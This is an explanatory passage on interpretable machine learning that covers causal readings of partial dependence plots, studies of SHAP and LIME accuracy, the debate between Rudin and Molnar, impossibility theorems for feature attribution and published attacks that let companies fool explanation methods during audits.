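The curve rises clearly between grades 8 and 17 on a 20-point scale, where the bands are narrow. Below 8 and above 17, the bands are wide and most of the uncertainty comes from the model, so the true average could be far from the curve.

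Laura could have averaged the actual mathematics grades without any model. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a model worthwhile when the features are easy to collect but the outcome is expensive to measure or lies in the future. The model then fills gaps between observations. When a direct calculation is more reliable, they advise against using a model.

The second step also excludes questions such as whether extra tutoring in Portuguese would raise mathematics grades, because even a perfect predictor of grades describes only which grades occur together.

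### Causes, effects and proxies

In the pitfalls paper, Molnar and colleagues sampled five features and an outcome from a known causal structure in which every relationship is linear with a coefficient of 1. With its coefficients rounded to two decimals, a linear regression then gave

$$\hat y=0.33x_1+0.32x_2-0.33x_3+0.34x_4+0.33x_5$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.943, meaning that it accounted for 94.3% of the outcome's variance. The five coefficients are almost equal in size, yet $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ do not cause the outcome.

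An invented structure with the same ingredients shows how such an equation can arise. Let every noise term have a variance of 1, and let

$$x_2=x_1+\text{noise},\quad Y=x_1+x_2+\text{noise},\quad x_4=Y+\text{noise},\quad x_5=Y+x_3+\text{noise}$$

A model that has to guess $Y$ now has three clues. The sum $x_1+x_2$ comes from the causes. The feature $x_4$ is an effect of $Y$, as a fever is of an infection. The difference $x_5-x_3$ is a second effect, cleaned of an outside influence. Each clue misses $Y$ by an independent error of the same size, so the best guess is their average:

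$$\hat y=\tfrac13\,(x_1+x_2-x_3+x_4+x_5)$$

The model's $R^2$ is 17/18, or 0.944. Training optimizes only for predictive accuracy, so an effect of $Y$ is as useful as a cause. Even $x_3$, which has no connection to $Y$, gets a coefficient because it helps the model extract information about $Y$ from $x_5$.

If someone intervened to raise $x_4$ by 1, the prediction would rise by a third, but the outcome would not change. The coefficients of the real causes are misleading too. Raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the outcome by 2, with 1 coming directly and 1 through $x_2$, but the coefficient of $x_1$ is only a third. The model would predict the full change only after $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ had also responded, and a PDP holds those features fixed.

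### When a PDP does show a causal effect

Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal interpretations of black-box models* (2019), linked the PDP to a formula from Judea Pearl's theory of causality:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x)]=\mathbb{E}_{X_C}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S=x,\,X_C]\,\bigr]$$

The left side is the average outcome if someone set the feature $X_S$ to $x$ for everybody. If a model has learned the inner average on the right, the right side is the model's PDP. The formula holds only if the other features $X_C$ form a valid adjustment set. By Pearl's backdoor criterion, $X_C$ is valid if it contains nothing that $X_S$ affects and blocks every path between $X_S$ and the outcome that starts with an arrow into $X_S$. Blocking these paths usually means accounting for the common causes of $X_S$ and the outcome.

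Suppose, as an invented example, that a farmer has 20 plots and puts most of the fertiliser on poor soil.

| Soil | Fertilised | Plots | Yield per plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 2 | 12 |
| Good | No | 8 | 10 |
| Poor | Yes | 8 | 6 |
| Poor | No | 2 | 4 |

Fertiliser adds 2 to the yield on either soil. But fertilised plots yield 7.2 on average and unfertilised ones 8.8, because the soil affects both the farmer's decision and the harvest. A model that uses fertiliser alone would make fertiliser look harmful. If soil is also a feature and nothing else influences the farmer's choice, soil is a valid adjustment set. The PDP then averages predictions over all 20 plots, giving 9 with fertiliser and 7 without, and the difference of 2 is the causal effect.

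Adding more features can spoil this. If fertiliser works by making leaves grow and the model also includes leaf area in July, it no longer needs the fertiliser column, and the PDP for fertiliser goes flat. Leaf area is a consequence of the treatment, so it doesn't belong in the set.

The conditional plot would be the wrong choice here because it reproduces the raw averages of 7.2 and 8.8. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend conditional methods for learning about associations, but the average causal effect comes from the marginal PDP. The marginal PDP may rely on extrapolation, however. If the farmer had never fertilised good soil, the data would contain no evidence for a quarter of the table.

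In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show how these conditions fail in a business setting. The article is part of SHAP's documentation, and its Microsoft authors include Scott Lundberg, who co-developed SHAP. They simulated 10,000 customers and trained xgboost to predict who would renew a subscription. In the SHAP values, reporting more bugs raises a customer's predicted chance of renewing, and larger discounts lower it. In the simulation itself, reporting bugs has no effect on renewal, and discounts slightly increase it. Both patterns arise from how much a customer needs the product, which the model cannot observe. Customers who need it more report more bugs, and salespeople give discounts to customers who are reluctant to renew.

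Advertising had no effect on renewal. The model's other features included both causes of advertising, monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, so they formed a valid adjustment set. SHAP still showed a positive effect for advertising, because XGBoost tends to fit simple models and advertising summarized those two features, which did drive renewal. Including the right features is therefore not enough if the model has not learned the right function of them.

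Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning to separate advertising from its causes. Molnar has also recommended this method as an addition to supervised learning. One model predicts advertising from the other features, a second predicts renewal from the same features, and a third step tests whether the parts of advertising and renewal that these models leave unexplained are related. They found no evidence that advertising affects renewal (p = 0.85). For discounts, the same method still estimated a large negative effect, because no calculation can adjust for an unmeasured variable. An experiment with randomly assigned discounts could determine their effect on renewal.

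Such assumptions have to come from knowledge of the subject, a theme of *Supervised Machine Learning for Science* (2024), which Molnar wrote with the philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben. They defend machine learning in research but call it unsuitable for science in its raw form because it lacks interpretability, causality and measures of uncertainty. Only one chapter is about interpretability, and others cover domain knowledge, robustness and reporting. In his newsletter post *Supervised Machine Learning for Science is published*, Molnar credits the causality chapter to Freiesleben.

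### A test of SHAP and LIME

Researchers often skip these precautions. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) read 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the black box's outputs for artificial cases near the one in question. In 42% of the papers, the researchers drew conclusions about the data from explanations of the model, and another 15% were ambiguous.

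To test whether such conclusions hold, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten features and a linear approval rule, then trained a neural network that predicted the decisions with 86% accuracy. For 100 applicants, they checked whether the explanations matched the rule on the sign of each feature's effect, the ranking of the features, and which features were most important. SHAP did no better than random numbers on signs and rankings. LIME did better than SHAP on all three measures, but still poorly.

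They repeated the test on 100 synthetic data sets with independent features, noise-free linear rules and accurate models. With more than 20 features, SHAP generally got fewer than half of the signs right, and LIME about half.

Much of SHAP's failure follows from its definition. A SHAP value compares a case with the average, as with the kiosk's hours of sunshine, so its sign flips for everyone below the feature's mean. One simulated applicant, John, had no late payments, and SHAP gave late payments the largest positive value. That value is correct for John, because his clean record helped him, but it would be wrong to read it as "late payments help". For a feature spread evenly around its mean, even a perfect explanation of a perfect linear model would fail the sign test half of the time.

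The SHAP value for John's marriage is more troubling. Being married slightly raised the chance of approval, and John was married, so the value should have been positive. It was negative, and the definition of a SHAP value cannot explain why.

The results were therefore more informative when Ragodos and colleagues divided each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean. The average rank correlation with the true order rose from near 0 to about 0.6, although the signs for marriage and for having a cosigner got worse. The scores also improved when the network predicted better and when the features were independent, as one would expect from Molnar's conditions. But they remained imperfect even for a network that separated approvals from rejections almost perfectly. A network can get the decisions right using a different combination of features from the one in the rule. Ragodos and colleagues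 conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the data, which researchers then have to test by other means.

### Equally accurate models

Ragodos and colleagues also tried their adjustments on real mortgage applications. Since nobody knows the true rule for these data, they took the coefficients of a published logistic regression as the truth. But those coefficients describe the world only if the regression has the right form.

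Molnar writes in *Methods Overview* that a readable model makes it easy to learn about the model itself, but that learning about the world from it requires an argument that its structure reflects the world. Statisticians need many assumptions to make that argument, and it becomes harder to make if a less readable model predicts better. Laura's first model was a regression on the Portuguese grade alone, with a slope of 0.77 and a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.91. The interval is valid only if the relationship is linear and the errors behave as assumed.

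Several models often predict about equally well but describe the data differently. Molnar calls this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four incompatible versions of a murder story each explain the events. In the 2023 paper, a researcher predicts heart disease in 918 people. Her logistic regression has an error of 0.130 and her random forest 0.125. She interprets the forest, but so small a difference is weak evidence that it describes the disease better. The loan simulation is a clearer case. A network with two hidden units and one with 100 predicted almost equally well, but the smaller network's explanations agreed better with the true rule.

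Confidence intervals from refits don't cover this kind of disagreement, because every refit uses the same algorithm. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting the range of a feature's importance across all models whose accuracy is close to the best. Another option is to average the explanations of several models. When Ragodos and colleagues did this with ten networks, LIME recovered more of the true signs and its ranking improved, while SHAP showed no significant change. Averaging can remove differences that arose by chance, but it won't correct for a proxy that all ten networks rely on.

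## Should explanations of complex models be trusted?

An analyst could avoid many of these problems by training only models that need no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recommends this wherever a prediction can seriously harm someone, as in decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment. Molnar accepts part of her argument, but he would not restrict people to interpretable models.

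### The case for replacing black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disputes the common belief that more complicated models necessarily predict better. For tables of data with meaningful features, she argues, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than much simpler models once analysts have prepared the data well. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. When the data was held fixed, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and starting again, and the most accurate models it found were sparse ones.

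Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, yet Rudin reports that three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences are equally accurate. The long form also invites mistakes. If people mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, the chance of at least one error among 130 entries is

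$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73$$

Rudin objects to explanations themselves, defining an explanation as a second model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the original, so any explanation that is still needed must be wrong somewhere. Even if the two models agree closely, they may use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, in which case a linear model would not fully adjust for age and criminal history. Because race is correlated with both, its coefficient could reflect some of their remaining effect.

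This argument applies to LIME, which fits a substitute model, but less well to PFI or a PDP. Neither tries to reproduce individual predictions, and a PDP's curve of average predictions can be exactly right as an average. Rudin would rather call such results "summary statistics" or "trends" than explanations. Molnar calls them "descriptive statistics" in his dissertation, which is almost the same, so the two disagree more about when to rely on these methods than about what they are.

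### Which model to start with

In an early thread answering five objections to interpretability, Molnar advised people to build the best-performing model and then interpret it. The 2020 pitfalls paper, which he wrote with colleagues, instead recommends starting with a linear regression or a short decision tree and adding complexity gradually, for instance through a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Under this approach, a complex model is justified only if it improves performance enough to matter.

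In his 2023 book on SHAP, Molnar raised two objections to using only readable models. The first is that nobody has a clear definition of "interpretable". A linear regression becomes hard to read if it has thousands of features or predicts the logarithm of the outcome, and some people can't read even a simple one. The second is that the models that predict best, such as boosted trees for tables and transformers for text, are often hard to read. With a less accurate model, a company could lose sales, or a hospital could miss cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

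In January 2025, Molnar (2025) announced a newsletter post titled *Why I almost stopped working on Interpretable Machine Learning*, writing that he had come to dread working on the book but had found the motivation again. In the third edition, he tells readers to "mix and match approaches". He also concedes an important point to Rudin, whom he cites. In *Methods Overview*, he writes that SHAP and LIME are themselves a kind of model on top of the model they explain, so they may be unsuitable for justifying high-stakes decisions. He adds that models that are interpretable by design are good for this purpose because they often show faithfully how a prediction came about.

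When a model is not readable, he considers two other methods better suited to justification because they report the model's raw predictions. A ceteris paribus plot is the ICE curve of a single case. On the kiosk's third day, the model predicts 13 boxes with five hours of sun, 9 with three hours and 5 with one. A counterfactual explanation starts from a desired prediction and looks for a change that would produce it. For the model to predict 9 boxes, the day would have needed two fewer hours of sun. Anyone who can run the model can check these statements, but they describe only the model, and if features are linked, the altered case may be impossible.

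An analyst can settle the dispute with Rudin about accuracy for each data set by training both kinds of model, as the pitfalls paper recommends. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), did so with US census data on income. Their GAM had a test accuracy of 0.907 and their boosted trees 0.904. With results like these, an analyst has little reason to choose the boosted trees and then explain them with SHAP. For images, Rudin accepts that deep networks predict much better, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into them. Molnar's book lists one such network, ProtoViT, which classifies an image using a weighted sum of prototypes, special images from the training data.

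### The toaster argument

Molnar thinks people who use a complex model should explain it, even though the methods have flaws. He argues this in a newsletter post, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* (XAI stands for explainable AI). He criticizes what he calls "explainability perfectionism", the view that people should not rely on these methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. He accepts such criticism as guidance for research, but says that in practice it ensures nothing gets done. He recalls working with a statistician who kept adding requirements to every analysis and listing problems that no one could solve, which made it hard to decide anything.

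Molnar once touched the heating element of a toaster with a spoon because he wanted to watch drops of water cool it. The fuse had blown, and he was unharmed. He still thinks toasters do more good than harm, and he argues that a scenario in which an explanation method misleads likewise isn't enough reason to abandon it. The logic is correct, but people notice when they get an electric shock, and a fuse limits the damage. A misleading SHAP chart looks exactly like a sound one, so an analyst can keep using it without learning that anything is wrong.

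The argument also needs evidence that the methods do more good than harm. Molnar admits this is hardly feasible to measure, because researchers would need a representative sample of all real applications and a way to score success. He instead offers his own experience, which he calls anecdotal. Even with correlated features, PDPs and accumulated local effects plots usually looked similar to him, and PFI, PDPs and SHAP usually gave a coherent picture of a model.

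Such agreement is weaker support than it seems because the methods can share an error. They all query the same model, and several use the same kinds of artificial rows. If the model relies on a proxy, they may all report the proxy as important. Agreement is good evidence about what the model responds to, which is the claim Molnar makes, but it adds little evidence about the world.

His more theoretical evidence comes from applying SHAP to simple models. When plotted against the feature, a feature's SHAP values reproduce the slope of a linear regression or the fitted curve of a GAM. This counts in SHAP's favour, since a method that failed this check would deserve no trust. But people can already interpret these models without SHAP, and Molnar acknowledges that interpretation becomes trickier once features interact.

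Giving no explanation can also cause problems, because people may invent their own. In his SHAP book, Molnar describes Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospitals that gave nurses a risk score without reasons. Doctors asked why a patient who didn't look septic had a high score, and the nurses felt responsible for answering. One nurse assumed that the model was reacting to particular words in the medical record, although its developers had not trained it on text. Another misunderstood how laboratory values affected the score. It is unclear from this case whether a SHAP chart would have left the nurses better informed.

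Imperfect explanation methods are easiest to justify when someone can easily check what they suggest. In DataTalks.Club's podcast interview *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar recalled a competition in which his model's error suddenly fell. A SHAP ranking placed one feature far up the list, and he quickly discovered that he had accidentally included a version of the target among the features. He only needed the ranking to find the right column. He also said that nobody should rely on a single method, but that he would pick SHAP if he had to choose one.

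### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A SHAP value can also be correct but useless for a particular question. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a large family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients, a technique for neural networks. These methods are complete, meaning that the values for all features add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those two models.

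Suppose someone uses such values to decide whether a small increase in a feature would raise the prediction. Sensitivity is the share of rising cases that the person identifies correctly, and specificity is the share of other cases identified correctly. If the model may come from a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, no rule based on the attributions alone can guarantee that

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}>1$$

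A coin toss already achieves a total of 1.

An invented example shows why. Two models predict ice-cream sales from a single feature, hours of sunshine, which takes five equally common values in the reference data.

| Hours of sun | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes predicted by model A | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Boxes predicted by model B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Both models predict 4 boxes on average and 6 boxes at three hours of sun. Since there is only one feature, its SHAP value must be 6 − 4 = +2 in each case. But a fourth hour of sun raises model A's prediction to 8 and lowers model B's to 2. The owner can't tell from the +2 which will happen, but can find out by running the model once with four hours. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* reaches the same practical conclusion, that once people have defined their task, repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform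 many elaborate attribution methods.

Molnar's demonstration with GAMs still holds despite this result, because it uses many SHAP values. If the owner plotted the values for all five amounts of sun, the plots would show that one model's prediction rises after three hours and the other's falls. Only the inference from a single case fails. His SHAP book has a section on how SHAP values differ from a "what-if" analysis, and ceteris paribus plots carry out the direct evaluation that the theorem supports. His caveats cover this problem well, though his general statement in the newsletter that SHAP is "well connected with what the model actually does" is too reassuring for individual predictions. The theorem describes what can happen in a rich class of models, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is no better than chance on every trained network.

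Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a separate limit for rankings, with 305 theorems that they verified in the proof-checking language Lean. When features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once, where "complete" now means that it orders every pair of features. With two nearly identical thermometers, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run may produce one that relies more on the second. A ranking that follows each model will change between runs, and one that never changes will sometimes be wrong about the model being explained. Caraker and colleagues resolve the problem by averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models, which would bring the two thermometers close to a tie. Molnar's warning about copied columns already covers the cause, but the theorem also shows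 that a better importance score can't remove the conflict.

### Explanations designed to mislead

So far this section has assumed an honest analyst, but a company that wants to hide discrimination may control the model, the data or both. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to fool LIME and SHAP. Their classifier contains a detector that recognises the artificial rows these methods create. It can decide by race for real people and use a harmless feature for artificial rows. Since LIME and SHAP learn about the model mainly from artificial rows, their explanations show the harmless rule. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported on this line of research in *Bias Goes Undercover*.

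The attack works because the explanation depends on predictions for cases that don't occur, such as the 100 kg baby. Methods that stay closer to the data make such cases harder to detect. Molnar's SHAP book warns that people can fool SHAP and lists unrealistic data as a separate limitation.

A more recent attack changes the explainer's input and leaves the model unchanged. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, imagine an auditor who can query a company's model but receives data the company has already processed. They trained XGBoost to predict income for 46,144 people and public health insurance for 25,524, then changed only how the explainer received age or race. For one person, grouping age into 12 equal ranges moved age from the most important feature to the fifth. In the insurance data, merging White and Black people into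 one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

The altered explanations still usually matched the model's decisions, so an auditor who checked only for a match would rarely notice a problem. With age divided into only two groups, the SHAP values added up to the model's original decision for 88.6% of people in the income data and 94.4% in the insurance data. For the groupings of race, the figure was at least 98%.

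Hwang and colleagues also retrained the model on each version of the data, and age sometimes moved by up to 20 places in the importance ranking. A model that receives only broad age groups has less information about age, so these shifts are less worrying than they sound. The attack on a fixed model is more serious, but even there the explanation describes the model combined with the company's grouping, not the model's response to a person's actual age. An auditor with the raw data could discover the difference by recomputing the SHAP values.

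Molnar's caveats only partly address this attack. In *Methods Overview*, he lists as an advantage that some methods can explain a model through a different representation of its features, such as patches of an image instead of pixels. He also values the freedom to choose the reference data. A dishonest company can exploit both freedoms. Hwang and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Fool SHAP, which makes a protected feature appear less important by biasing the selection of reference data. In an audit, the auditor should therefore choose both the feature representation and the reference data.

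### Looking inside the network

An auditor with full access could also examine the model's internal parts. Molnar's book covers several methods for doing this with neural networks, including ways to find which features and concepts a network has learned. He thinks they are best for learning about the model itself, and says that conclusions about the data need a theoretical justification, as they do for readable models. But internal access doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter for a classification, look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the image the network uses, but not how it uses it. Molnar also writes in *Methods Overview* that people have no chance of following the exact path from input to prediction, because millions of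 weights interact in complex ways.

### Misread charts

An accurate explanation can still mislead someone who misreads it. Kaur and colleagues tested this with eleven data scientists. They planted problems in the census data, such as replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at that age. The data scientists then explored the data and a trained model, six with a GAM and five with SHAP.

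On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Only four questioned the jump at 38, and only one noticed that three names for federal employees meant the same thing. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant wrote of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues gave about half of the participants charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident in the model but considered it just as ready for use. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment. For each type of chart, at most 5.6% accurately described what the score on the axis meant. More experienced respondents read the charts more accurately and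 were more cautious about deployment.

The GAM group read its charts more accurately than the SHAP group and found the task less demanding, which supports Rudin's preference for readable models. But many people misread the GAM charts too, so using a readable model doesn't fully solve the problem. Molnar warns in his books that people can misinterpret SHAP values, and he urges analysts to state their goal first. Most participants misunderstood the charts despite having access to written tutorials, which suggests that written warnings alone will not prevent such mistakes. Every participant used one of the two tools, so the study can't show whether data scientists would have made better or worse decisions without an explanation.
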